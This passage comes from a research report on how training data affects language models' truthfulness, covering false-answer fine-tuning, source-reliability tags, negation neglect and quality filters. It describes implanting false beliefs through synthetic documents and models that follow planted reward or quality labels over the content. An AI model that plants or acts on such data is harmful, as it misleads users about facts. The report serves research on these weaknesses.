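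Their second test was more ambitious. They fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 20%, which concern unrelated facts. Learning that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't tell anyone whether one day's weather reflects the climate. They fine-tuned a second copy on false answers, and others on ordinary questions from two existing datasets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO, to see what practice at answering questions does by itself. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers:

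| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic grader | TruthfulQA, human graders | Other misconceptions, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Depending on the fine-tuning examples, truthfulness rose from 39% to 74% or fell to 10% on questions whose answers the model could not have learned from those examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary question answering did not produce the gain. Truthfulness also improved when the researchers left a whole category, such as conspiracies or superstitions, out of fine-tuning, and using a fifth of the questions worked about as well as using four fifths. These results are consistent with a model that already has both true and false answers available and quickly learns which kind to give.

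But Joshi and colleagues raise a simpler explanation in a footnote. TruthfulQA may contain superficial patterns, because many of its questions assume something false and "no" is often the correct reply. A model could score well on every topic by learning to contradict the question, without representing a truthful author. This is a serious worry because Namjoo and colleagues found that negations help identify the true answers in a newer version of the benchmark.

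The last column of the table is a partial check because its 83 questions come from a different benchmark. On these questions, fine-tuning on true answers raised truthfulness by only five points, well within the margin of error of about ten points either way. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it by 23 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. This is decent evidence that a model can learn to be generally untruthful from a few hundred examples, but the evidence that it can learn to be generally truthful this way is weaker than the headline figure of 74% suggests.

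Joshi and colleagues conclude that some features allow a model to group truthful authors, but they say that without knowing what those features are, it is hard to conclude that the model has robustly learned what truth is.

### One false statement predicts another

A model might also detect that an author is unreliable from a false statement the author has just made, even if the style gives no sign of it. This assumes what Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than other people to write next that the Earth is flat.

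They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had judged whether each event mentioned had certainly happened or certainly not happened. About 2.1% of the mentions were certainly false. If false mentions were spread at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was 0.09%, about twice as high.

This is weaker support than it looks, because the labels record whether events happened, not whether the reporting was accurate. An accurate article about a cancelled football match may mention a kick-off, a goal and a victory parade that never took place, and all three would count as false. The hypothesis is plausible for other reasons, but this measurement doesn't show how strongly mistaken claims cluster on the web.

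Ravfogel and colleagues then worked out what a model would gain from tracking the truth if the hypothesis holds. In their artificial corpus, each text contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "the capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from a list of A possible attributes.

Consider a model that has memorised all the correct attributes and is about to predict the last one. Suppose first that it ignores whether the earlier statement was true. The best it can do is to give the correct attribute a probability of ρ and divide the remaining 1 − ρ equally over the list. (This ignores the small chance that a random draw happens to be correct, which vanishes as the list gets long.) Its average loss is

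$$L_{\text{ignore}}=-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{A}$$

Now suppose that it checks the first statement. If "Paris" was correct, the second attribute will be correct too, so the model can predict it with certainty and lose nothing. If the text said "Rome", the second attribute is a random draw, and the best possible loss is ln A. This happens in a fraction 1 − ρ of texts, so the average loss is

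$$L_{\text{track}}=(1-\rho)\ln A$$

The logarithm of the fraction in the first formula splits into ln(1 − ρ) − ln A, and the terms with A cancel when we subtract. What remains is the binary entropy of ρ:

$$L_{\text{ignore}}-L_{\text{track}}=-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)=H(\rho)$$

Ravfogel and colleagues treat whether a text is true as one "truth bit", and tracking it lowers a model's prediction loss by the amount of uncertainty in that bit. The reduction is largest when true and false texts are equally common, at 0.69 nats per prediction. It falls to 0.056 when 99% of texts are true, and to zero when all of them are. Tracking truth helps only because the two statements in a text are linked. If the second attribute were right or wrong independently of the first, checking the first would not help predict the second.

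### How a small network learns to detect falsehood

Ravfogel and colleagues trained very small transformers on this corpus, with 512 subjects and 99% true texts, and found two phases. In roughly the first 1,000 training steps, the model memorised the facts and predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even when the first statement was false. After about 7,500 steps, or roughly a million texts, a simple classifier could suddenly separate true texts from false ones using the model's activations. At about the same time, the model's predictions became less confident after a false statement.

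This order makes sense, since a model can't classify "Rome" as wrong until it has learned that the answer is "Paris". The delay was longer when false texts were rarer. When there were none, models that could adjust all their weights never learned the distinction.

In the simplest version of the network, the researchers could trace how the detection works:

1. The model retrieves the attribute it has memorised for the first subject, "Paris".
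2. It subtracts the attribute that the text actually gives. If they match, they largely cancel and leave little behind. If the text gives "Rome", both remain, and the resulting vector of activations is longer.
3. A standard component called layer normalisation then rescales every vector to the same length. After a match, the vector was short, so rescaling magnifies everything else in it, including the prediction for the second subject. After a mismatch, the leftovers take up much of the fixed length and the prediction ends up weaker.

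The model's predictions are therefore more confident after a true statement than after a false one. Normalisation also places the two cases on opposite sides of a flat boundary, so a linear probe can separate them. Researchers call this encoding truth linearly. Both effects can arise even when true and false texts have the same style.

Larger models show some of the same behaviour. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model, simple sentences about the languages people speak. The model assigned the correct answer about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. The researchers could partly reverse this drop by adding the average difference between the model's activations for true and false sentences, which suggests that the model uses this difference when it answers.

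The researchers also examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on ordinary text, from different points in its training. The share of facts it could complete rose from 24% at step 3,000 to 82% at step 80,000, and then slowly to 88%. The gap between its uncertainty after false contexts and after true ones kept growing, even late in training. But the two phases overlapped much more than in the small networks, and the researchers found no evidence that normalisation produces the separation in this model. The circuit shows one way a truth encoding can arise, but the process may be different in large models.

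In all of this work, "true" means the answer that appears most often in training. The artificial corpus has no other standard of truth. The tests on Llama can't separate frequency from correctness, because the most common answer on the web about which languages people speak is usually also correct. A popular myth, however, can be the most common answer and still be wrong. If most documents say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the same mechanism would lead a model to treat the myth as true and a rheumatologist's correction as false. The model might then become less confident in the other medical facts on her page.

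The false attributes in this corpus are also scattered, so the model can infer from a false statement only that what follows is unpredictable. But when a community shares false beliefs, its next claim is quite predictable to anyone who knows those beliefs. A model that inferred that a text came from such a community would have reason to predict the next false claim confidently. That is closer to the persona hypothesis, in which the model can give a false answer as well as a true one.

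### Memory against the prompt

People often give a model a document and ask about its contents, and the document may contradict what the model learned in training. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied which properties of a training corpus determine whether the model then relies on its memory or on the prompt. The paper appeared at ACL 2026.

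Researchers invented 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major, and trained a small transformer on short biographies of them. In three tests, the model had to recall facts about these people with no help, find facts in a prompt about people it had never encountered, and answer questions about people it had trained on when the prompt gave false details.

When each document stated a fact only once, the model learned to recall facts but not to read them from a prompt. When each document contained two differently worded paragraphs about the same person, the model learned to do both, because it had to predict the first mention of a fact from memory but could copy the second from the first. However, this model followed the prompt whenever the prompt conflicted with a memorized fact, even for people whose details it had memorized very well.

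Kim and colleagues next introduced contradictions into the documents by changing a small proportion of the details in the first paragraph and leaving the later one correct. An error rate of 1% was enough to change the model's behaviour. Early in training it still followed the prompt, but as its recall improved it relied increasingly on memorised details instead. This is probably because copying from the first paragraph could now be right at most about 99% of the time, so memory became more accurate once the model's recall exceeded that rate.

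The model also became worse at reading facts in the prompt about unfamiliar people, whose details it had not memorized. Kim and colleagues suggest that it lost this ability because it needed it less and less. With an error rate of 1%, it found the right detail in the prompt only 31.5% of the time by the end of training.

A more natural distribution of facts prevented much of this decline. In the first corpora, every person appeared equally often. Kim and colleagues then skewed the distribution so that the second most common person appeared half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Training therefore continued to include people whose facts the model hadn't learned well, so it still had to use the context.

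| Details changed in the first paragraph | Reads the prompt correctly, equal frequencies | Reads the prompt correctly, skewed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

With skewed frequencies and an error rate of 1%, the model came to rely on its memory for the most common 5% of people and on the prompt for the rarest 5%. It sometimes followed the prompt about a rare person even though it could recall the correct detail unaided. When the frequencies were skewed but the corpus had no contradictions, the model mostly followed the prompt, however confident it was.

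Kim and colleagues conclude that a model needs all three properties to use both sources well, and that cleaning a corpus too aggressively could therefore do harm. This is a useful warning about removing repetition and contradictions within documents. Removing identical copies of whole documents does not remove that repetition, since an article that states a fact twice still does so in the copy that is kept.

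The experiment also suggests that popular errors may be hard to correct through a prompt. The model learned to rely on its memory for facts it had seen often, and in this corpus those memories were nearly always correct. On the web, frequency is a less reliable guide to truth. A model that had read the knuckle myth thousands of times might keep repeating it even when the prompt contains a good medical review, but readily adopt a false claim in the prompt about an obscure architect. This is an extrapolation, because Kim and colleagues didn't test coherent falsehoods, but it follows from the same reasoning about which source has been more reliable.

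### What small models and artificial facts can show

The main advantage of these experiments is that researchers can change one property of a corpus, retrain the model and measure the effect. A corpus audit can't establish causes, because reliable sources on the web also differ from unreliable ones in style, subject and popularity. The experiments also show that a model can learn to separate two kinds of statement without any truth labels.

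These experiments provide less evidence about truth itself, because in the invented worlds a true statement is whatever the researchers chose to call true or made more common. Krestnikov's mathematics is the exception, since 3(2x + 5) equals 6x + 15 whatever the corpus contains. A consistent false rule usually did about as well there as the correct one.

Even that result may understate the truth's advantage in a large corpus, where facts depend on each other. A false claim about geography can conflict with maps, train timetables and the plots of novels, whereas most of Krestnikov's problems stand alone. In one variant, Krestnikov added checks that tied each answer to a calculation in another area of mathematics. Models with 86 million parameters then preferred the true answer to a coherent error in 60.5% of comparisons, against 51.4% without the checks. The smallest models preferred it in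 70.9%. Krestnikov measured this only by comparing pairs of answers, so it is only weak evidence. It does suggest a more promising way for truth to win, because a false system would have to be consistent with the rest of the corpus as well as with itself. The knuckle myth might still survive, since very little else in a corpus depends on it.

Effect sizes in these models are also a poor guide to effect sizes in commercial ones. Krestnikov's results varied even between architectures of nearly the same size. The right answer's share against random errors on new problems was 56.8% in a Qwen3-style model with 418 million parameters. It was 51.2% in a GPT-2-style model with 413 million, close to what copying the corpus would give. Current models are far larger and learn from much more varied text, so the nine-point advantage over scattered errors could grow, shrink or disappear in them.

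## Experiments with source cues: whether models learn whom to trust

Most of the models in the experiments so far learned from small artificial corpora. Researchers have also fine-tuned large pretrained models on invented claims, each with a cue to its source or reliability, such as a newspaper's name, a random tag, a style of prose or an explicit warning. They then measured whether the cue changed how readily the model adopted the claim. Saying a model trusts a source means only that it adopts that source's claims more readily than another's.

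### Two invented news sources

*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a simple test of this kind. The researchers invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. TechNews might report that a chatbot replies in German, and BusinessNews that it gives wrong answers. For 40 of the chatbots, the fine-tuning data also included descriptions with no source attached, which agreed with one of the news sources. The researchers varied how often these descriptions agreed with TechNews. They then asked GPT-3 about the other 20 chatbots, for which the data contained only the two conflicting reports.

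| How often the unsourced text agreed with TechNews | How often GPT-3 gave TechNews's version for the other chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

GPT-3 had evidently learned which source to follow, since nothing else in the data favoured TechNews on those 20 chatbots. At 75% agreement, it gave TechNews's version more often than expected from TechNews's record alone, although sampling at a low temperature could produce the same excess. The test also required the model only to recall a description. When the researchers asked models to behave as the more reliable source had described, the early results were inconclusive.

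Two processes could explain the results in the table. The model might learn TechNews's claims more thoroughly during training, or it might store both versions and use TechNews's when it answers. This test can't distinguish between them because all 60 chatbots were in the same fine-tuning data.

### Random tags with a track record

Krasheninnikov et al. (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, dealt with this problem by splitting fine-tuning into two stages. They replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". Their data included definitions, which say whom an alias stands for, and question-answer pairs, which each give one fact about the alias, such as that xyz was a queen. The definitions and question-answer pairs are separate training examples, so the model has to connect them itself.

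Each definition begins with a tag, a random string of six characters. "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for instance, means that xyz is Cleopatra.

In stage one, the model trains on definitions and questions together. One tag marks reliable definitions, so if a definition with that tag identifies xyz as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz are true of Cleopatra. The other tag marks unreliable definitions, which might identify abc as Socrates when, according to the answers, abc lived in the United Kingdom. The tags are meaningless strings, and the researchers drew new ones for each of their 20 runs, so the model can't have learned anything about them in pretraining.

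In stage two, the model, Pythia-2.8B, trains on definitions of new aliases for new people, without any questions about them. Some definitions carry the reliable tag and others the unreliable one. The researchers then test the model on questions about the new aliases and count an answer as right if it fits the definition, whichever tag the definition carried. The model got more answers right when the definition had the reliable tag.

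This result is evidence that stage one changed how the model learns, because the model had no information about the new aliases before stage two, and nothing in stage two rewarded it for treating the tags differently. Its training loss was essentially the same for both sets of definitions, yet it could use one set better than the other to answer questions. The change came from ordinary training, without any algorithm designed to produce it, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues call it implicit meta-learning.

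The paper describes the differences as small but significant. The model also learned something from definitions with the unreliable tag, even though they were always wrong. In stage one, its answers were slightly worse for aliases with these definitions than for aliases with no definition.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested tags that were right only some of the time. When both tags were right half the time, the model treated them alike. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5%, the model absorbed the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones. The training answers about those same people contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones, so a tag's track record can outweigh direct evidence about a particular claim.

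Word order mattered too. The effect was strong only when the person's name came last in the definition. This is partly due to the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. But moving only the tag to the end also weakened or removed the effect. This makes sense because the model processes text from left to right, so a tag after the name can't influence its prediction of the name. A byline at the foot of a web page may likewise have less effect than one at the top.

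One result complicates the claim that the model learned to trust the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also asked the model directly for the name behind each alias. The gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was larger on this test, but a third tag, which the model had not seen in stage one, did better than the reliable one. They are unsure why. Perhaps the model mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag, although this wouldn't explain why a tag with a perfect record did worse than a new one. When they merged the two stages into one, the reliable tag did best. The evidence that models learn to tell a good source from a bad one is therefore stronger than the evidence that they learn to trust a good source more than an unfamiliar one.

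### How a tag could change learning

The effect grew with model size and first became noticeable at about one billion parameters. This may be because the test relies on knowledge that smaller models lack, such as the fact that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom. The effect weakened as the batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update) increased.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues think that the explanation may lie in gradients. The gradient of an example specifies how the loss on that example would change if each weight changed slightly, and training moves the weights a small step η in the direction that lowers the loss. After one step on a definition d, the loss on a related question q changes by approximately

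$$\Delta L_q\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_q\cdot\nabla L_d$$

where ∇L is the gradient. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and learning that xyz is Cleopatra also makes "queen" a more likely answer. If they are at right angles, the model can learn the definition perfectly and get no better at the question.

The researchers measured the angle between these gradients after stage one, before the model trained on any stage-two definitions. The angle was smaller for definitions with the reliable tag. The squared distance between the gradients was either no different or larger for the reliable tag, probably because those gradients were longer.

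It is less clear why stage one would align them. Earlier theoretical work suggests that training in small batches favours weights at which the gradients of different batches agree, and that this tendency fades as batches grow. The batch-size results are consistent with this, since the effect nearly disappeared when each update used the whole dataset. But the model's accuracy on everything else also fell, so the comparison is inconclusive.

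Alternatively, the model might store claims from the two tags separately and learn to retrieve claims from only one of the stores. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations while it answered questions, and the probes could not detect which tag had introduced an alias. The model is therefore unlikely to check the source when it answers, although it might retrieve claims from one place without representing the tag. The effect also appeared, weakly, in a small transformer trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image classifier, so it does not require a pretrained language model.

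### A preference for formal text

The experiments with random tags show that a model can learn a new cue in fine-tuning. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, looked for cues that pretrained models already respond to. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two biographies, with a different birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer in each. One version appeared in five passages in one style, and the other in five passages in another style. A newspaper-style passage might begin with the bare facts of a birth, while a novel-style one begins "Once upon a time".

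The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on both versions together. They wrote short statements of each version and measured how often the model gave one a higher probability than the other. A model with no preference would score 50%.

| Comparison | How often the model favoured the style named first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
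| Good or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media or novel | 50.2% |

The formal styles beat the informal ones and roughly tied with each other. Newspapers still won 64.8% of comparisons with novels when Li and colleagues wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, so the preference isn't simply for text that resembles the test statements.

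The results behind these averages vary widely. In the original test of newspapers against novels, the model favoured the newspaper's version for 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers. With the novel-style statements, the figure for birth dates fell to 57.0%, while the figure for majors rose from 63.7% to 83.5%. How strongly the model favours the newspaper on any one detail evidently depends a good deal on wording.

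The effect of source cues also varies between models. Pythia-6.9B favoured newspapers over social media 77.3% of the time, but good spelling over poor spelling only 53.3% of the time. Two Chinese models, tested on translated biographies, favoured newspapers over social media 57.2% and 60.1% of the time. Within the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers grew with model size.

"Trust" may be too strong a word for some of these results. Li and colleagues also trained models on one style at a time, with no conflicting version, and the models learned faster and more accurately from newspapers and scientific reports. Formal prose may just be easier to extract facts from, in which case a model would favor it when sources conflict without having learned anything about reliability.

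### Agreement with the rest of the data

Li and colleagues propose another explanation, the consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, models learn which features are common in text that agrees with other data, and then favour new claims that have those features. Newspapers would get their advantage because their reports usually match other documents.

To test this, the researchers invented two groups of newspapers, A and B, and attributed biographies to them by opening each with "According to" and the name of a paper. For some people, the data also contained biographies with no named source, and the researchers controlled how many of these agreed with each group. They tested the model only on the remaining people, for whom the data contained just one biography from group A and a conflicting one from group B.

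When the unsourced biographies supported the two groups equally, the model showed almost no preference. As the balance shifted towards A, the model increasingly favoured A's claims about people for whom it had no supporting evidence. At a ratio of nine to one, this preference kept growing until about the tenth pass through the data.

Li and colleagues got a similar result when every biography cited the same paper and only the volume number differed, below 1,000 for one group and above it for the other. They take this as a sign that models can use fairly complex cues. But a model could tell the two groups apart by counting digits, which is much easier than comparing numbers.

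They then applied the same design to newspapers and novels. The preference for newspapers disappeared when the supporting biographies favoured each style equally, and reversed when nine out of ten supported the novels. If newspaper prose were only easier to learn from, evidence about other people's biographies should not have removed its advantage, so the result is good evidence against that simpler explanation.

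The experiment shows that fine-tuning can undo or reverse the preference, but not how the preference arose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that cost kept them from manipulating the pretraining data, and that their findings on synthetic biographies may not carry over to real text.

If the hypothesis is right, models trust sources that agree with each other, so they would share the weakness of Dawid and Skene's method, which mistakes a group that repeats the same errors for a reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could poison a model because they seem to support each other.

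### Documents labelled false

In 2026, researchers found that models mostly learned a document's claims even when a plain statement said the document was false. They called this effect negation neglect. It is unexpected because if a model can learn that a meaningless tag goes with false claims, a plain statement should presumably work at least as well.

In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes many varied documents, such as news stories and textbook chapters, that all treat a chosen claim as true. Researchers then fine-tune a model on these documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that this often produces beliefs that the model applies in related tasks and defends in an argument. Beliefs that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were easier to dislodge.

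The negation researchers chose six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. They added several sentences at the start and end of each document saying that the story was false and nobody should believe it. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model from Alibaba, on each claim and tested it with 50 questions.

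| What the model received | Answers that treated the claim as true |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents labelled false, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Documents labelled false, in fine-tuning | 88.6% |
| Documents with no label, in fine-tuning | 92.4% |

The second row shows that the model could understand the warnings, because it mostly rejected the claims when the documents were in its prompt. After training on the same documents, it mostly accepted the claims, and the warnings reduced belief by less than four percentage points.

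Repeating the warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. A smaller Qwen model's belief in the claim still rose from 12% to more than 97% when the labels instead said it was fictional or gave it a low probability, such as 3%. The effect also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and in Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Two changes of wording worked better. Adding what really happened, such as the name of the sprinter who won, lowered belief to 39.9%. Putting the negation inside the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", lowered it to 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other. The 7% was for a claim about an invented man whom the documents repeatedly described as not being a dentist. The model denied that he was a dentist when asked an open question, but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank.

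The training loss may explain part of this. Training on a document with a warning at the top still makes the words "Ed Sheeran won" more probable, while training on a sentence that reads "did not win" makes a true statement more probable. But a model could in principle learn to predict the false sentence only after a warning, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers showed that models can learn this solution but do not keep it. They fine-tuned a model on the labelled documents together with 150 questions whose answers did not endorse the claim. The model did not adopt the claim, yet it predicted new documents of the same kind as well as it had without the questions, so both solutions fit the documents equally well. When the researchers removed the questions and continued training, belief in the claim quickly returned. They conclude that models have a bias towards representing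 such claims as true, but do not settle where that bias comes from.

In a short follow-up, the researchers put a paragraph describing the claim in front of each document and excluded that paragraph from the loss. The model did not come to believe the claim at all, presumably because it could copy the claim from the paragraph and did not have to store it. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that a model trained on repeated biographies learned to read a fact from the context when an earlier paragraph had already stated it.

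In the online discussion of these results, several readers doubted that the effect could extend to pretraining. One asked why models don't think Harry Potter is real if they ignore such labels. The researchers replied that many other documents make clear that he is fictional. They also reported an informal test in which half of the documents supported a claim and half denied it in the same sentence that stated it, and belief in the more outlandish claims fell to nearly zero.

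Other readers suspected the training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Changing the number of additional weights had little effect on the results, but the researchers had not tested full fine-tuning. Readers also suggested using lower learning rates and more varied data to make the training more like pretraining, and the researchers agreed both were worth trying.

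Retracted papers came up in the discussion as a possible example from real training data. Journals often add a retraction notice at the top of a paper and leave the text below unchanged. In rough early tests, the researchers found cases where a model repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. This may be negation neglect in practice, but the corpus may also have contained copies from before the retraction and articles discussing it.

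### Following the label instead of the content

When a label does influence a model, the model may rely on the label and ignore the content. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, tested this with labels on answers instead of sources. They fine-tuned three open models with eight or nine billion parameters on 8,000 multiple-choice questions about common sense. Each correct option had "(Reward: 5)" beside it, and each wrong one had "(Reward: 0)". Every training answer was correct, so a model could get every question right either by working out the answer or by looking for the 5.

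When Jia and Wu moved the 5 to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Models trained on the same questions without labels chose it only 12% to 16% of the time. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, since the models still answered 72% to 78% of questions correctly on average when the labels were absent. Replacing the word "Reward" with the nonsense word "Florp" produced the same dependence. When told to ignore the label, the two models tested still followed it 97% and 100% of the time.

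Models depended more on the label when it had been more reliable in training. In an experiment with science questions, a model followed a misleading label 5% of the time if the label had been right in half of the training examples, and 95% of the time if it had always been right. With mathematics problems, models switched to following the label when it was right about 86% to 94% of the time in training, depending on the model. Models trained with the half-reliable label solved 81% to 87% of these problems unaided, so the switch came roughly when the label became more accurate than the model's own work. That could explain the switch, but Jia and Wu suggest that following a label may simply be an easier rule to learn. They did not test either explanation.

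A small number of labelled training examples can be enough for a misleading label to lower a model's accuracy. When 61 of 6,000 training questions carried labels, accuracy with a misleading label was about 48% for Google's Gemma and 50% for Qwen3, compared with 82% and 67% in separate models trained without labels. When a tenth of the questions carried labels, accuracy fell to 8% and 10%. Each result comes from a single training run, and the models with and without labels took tests of different sizes, so the exact differences are uncertain.

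The habit also transferred to labels the model had not trained on. A Qwen3 model trained on reward numbers followed a misplaced "High" or "Low" quality label 80% of the time and a misplaced star rating 91% of the time. This matters for developers who add quality scores to training text, since a stranger could write a high score on a false page.

Models may have had some of this tendency before they were trained on labelled questions. A Qwen3 model fine-tuned on general instructions, with no labelled questions, followed misleading labels 60% of the time. Jia and Wu suggest that practice on unlabelled questions may suppress a habit the model already has. They also withdrew an earlier finding, that models prefer a reward label to a tag reading "Correct answer", after they failed to reproduce it. When they repeated the experiment, Qwen3 followed the reward label only 14% of the time when the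 two conflicted. They point out that this result only compares two labels, so it is not evidence that the model prefers the truth.

In this experiment, the label is in the prompt when the model answers, so the result only shows how a model uses a label it can see. A model could follow every quality label in its prompt without having formed different beliefs from high- and low-quality text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave out the tag when they question the model, so any effect must come from what the model has already learned.

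### Why a track record can work where a warning fails

It seems odd that a random string can reduce how much a model learns from a claim while several sentences of plain English barely do. One difference is that the tag in stage one of the tag experiment indicated whether a definition would help predict other training text, so a model could lower its loss by using the tag. In the experiments on negation neglect, no other training text depended on whether the documents were true, so a model could treat the warning as boilerplate without raising its loss.

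The negation researchers similarly suggest that models have rarely seen documents annotated in this way and so have not learned how to update on them. Their small-scale attempts to teach a model this had mixed or negative results. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) gives some reason to think that more examples would help. Its researchers fine-tuned a model on documents about many false facts, each with the relevant fact stated in a special tag at the beginning. They wanted the model to treat any new fact in such a tag as if it had learned it in pretraining. Belief in the tagged facts kept rising as the number of training facts increased, and on some tests it came close to what separate fine-tuning on each fact achieves. However, the tag marked claims to accept, and teaching a model to reject claims may be harder.

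The results are also less contradictory than they look, because the cue had to overcome much more in some experiments than in others. Li and colleagues gave the model two versions of each fact equally often, so a formal style only had to make the model favor one version, which it did in about 60% of comparisons. A warning had to stop the model from learning a claim that every fine-tuning document repeated, when the only competing version was what the model remembered from pretraining. Adding a competing version as a correction more than halved the rate of belief, which fits this explanation. Even in the tag experiments, the model learned a little from a source that was always wrong.

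Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a small test that falls between the two kinds of experiment, skipping stage one and replacing the random tags with the ordinary words "is" and "is not". The model did better on the "is" statements than on the "is not" statements when asked directly for a name, but not when asked about facts such as where the person had lived. Even a familiar negation had only a limited effect on what this model inferred.

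This suggests that in a corpus full of conflicting sources, source cues matter most when true versions of a claim appear about as often as false ones. A page that reprints an old email about knuckles and arthritis under the heading "False" might strengthen the myth, while one that says "cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" should weaken it. Nobody has tested this on ordinary web pages, and all of these experiments used fine-tuning, which trains a model repeatedly on a narrow set of claims. In pretraining, each claim appears among billions of other sentences, and a model could learn how reliable a source such as Wikipedia is from far more text.

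## Filtering, mixing and labelling sources in pretraining

During pretraining, developers can influence what a model learns from its sources by removing documents, changing how much text each source contributes, or labelling each page, for example with its web address. Researchers study these choices by pretraining models on different versions of a corpus and comparing their scores, usually on tests of knowledge.

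A model can score higher on such a test without repeating fewer falsehoods. Two of the most common tests are MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from law to chemistry, and ARC, which uses school science questions. Few of their questions include a wrong answer that many people believe, so a model can improve on both by learning more facts and still say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. TruthfulQA is an imperfect measure of how often models repeat such misconceptions, and very few pretraining experiments report scores on it.

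### What a filter takes as quality

Many quality filters are classifiers that learn to tell a reference collection from ordinary web pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the one that OpenAI used for GPT-3 from its published description. They trained it on 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and pages that were popular on Reddit, and on 240 million words of unselected Common Crawl text. It learns a weight for each word or short phrase and scores a page like this:

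$$P(\text{high quality})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j w_j x_j)}}$$

Here x_j measures how often phrase j appears on the page, w_j is the weight of that phrase, and b is a constant. A phrase that is more common in the reference collection than on ordinary pages tends to get a positive weight, which raises the score. The finished classifier told the two kinds of text apart about 92% of the time. A page therefore counts as high quality if it resembles the reference collection, and no one marks pages as true or false.

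To find out whose writing the filter would remove, Gururangan and colleagues scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered a score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. Larger schools and schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas had higher average scores. Each of these social effects was small (a doubling of local home values was associated with one extra point), and together they explained only 14% of the variation between schools. But they add up, because they all favour the same kind of author.

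The most important result for this report is that Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference (p = 0.085) between the scores of news articles from outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and those from outlets they rate as unreliable. They scored about 9,900 articles from the first group and 7,700 from the second, so a large difference would almost certainly have shown up.

The filter's scores also differed from other human judgements. Its scores for 12,100 English proficiency essays had a correlation of 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended much more on the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored high, while essays about travelling in a group, which invite personal stories, scored low. Poetry and drama that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

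If reliable and unreliable authors get the same scores, a filter can shrink a corpus without changing the balance of claims in it. Of the 100 documents about knuckles, 40 are correct. A filter that keeps a fifth of them for reasons unrelated to accuracy leaves about 8 correct documents and 12 wrong ones, so the correct share is still 40%. A filter that kept only the documents in a clinical style, as in the earlier example with experts, would raise that share to about 71%. Filtering helps against a misconception only to the extent that quality scores correlate with accuracy on that subject. This correlation seems weak among the professional-looking articles covered by the news result, but it may be stronger when a filter separates encyclopedias from spam.

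### Filters and knowledge

An early systematic test of quality filtering was by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on altered versions of C4 and The Pile. For the filtering experiments, they used the classifier behind Google's PaLM and GLaM models, which takes Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as its reference, and removed different amounts of C4. They then fine-tuned each model on question answering before testing it. The table gives the change relative to a model trained on everything:

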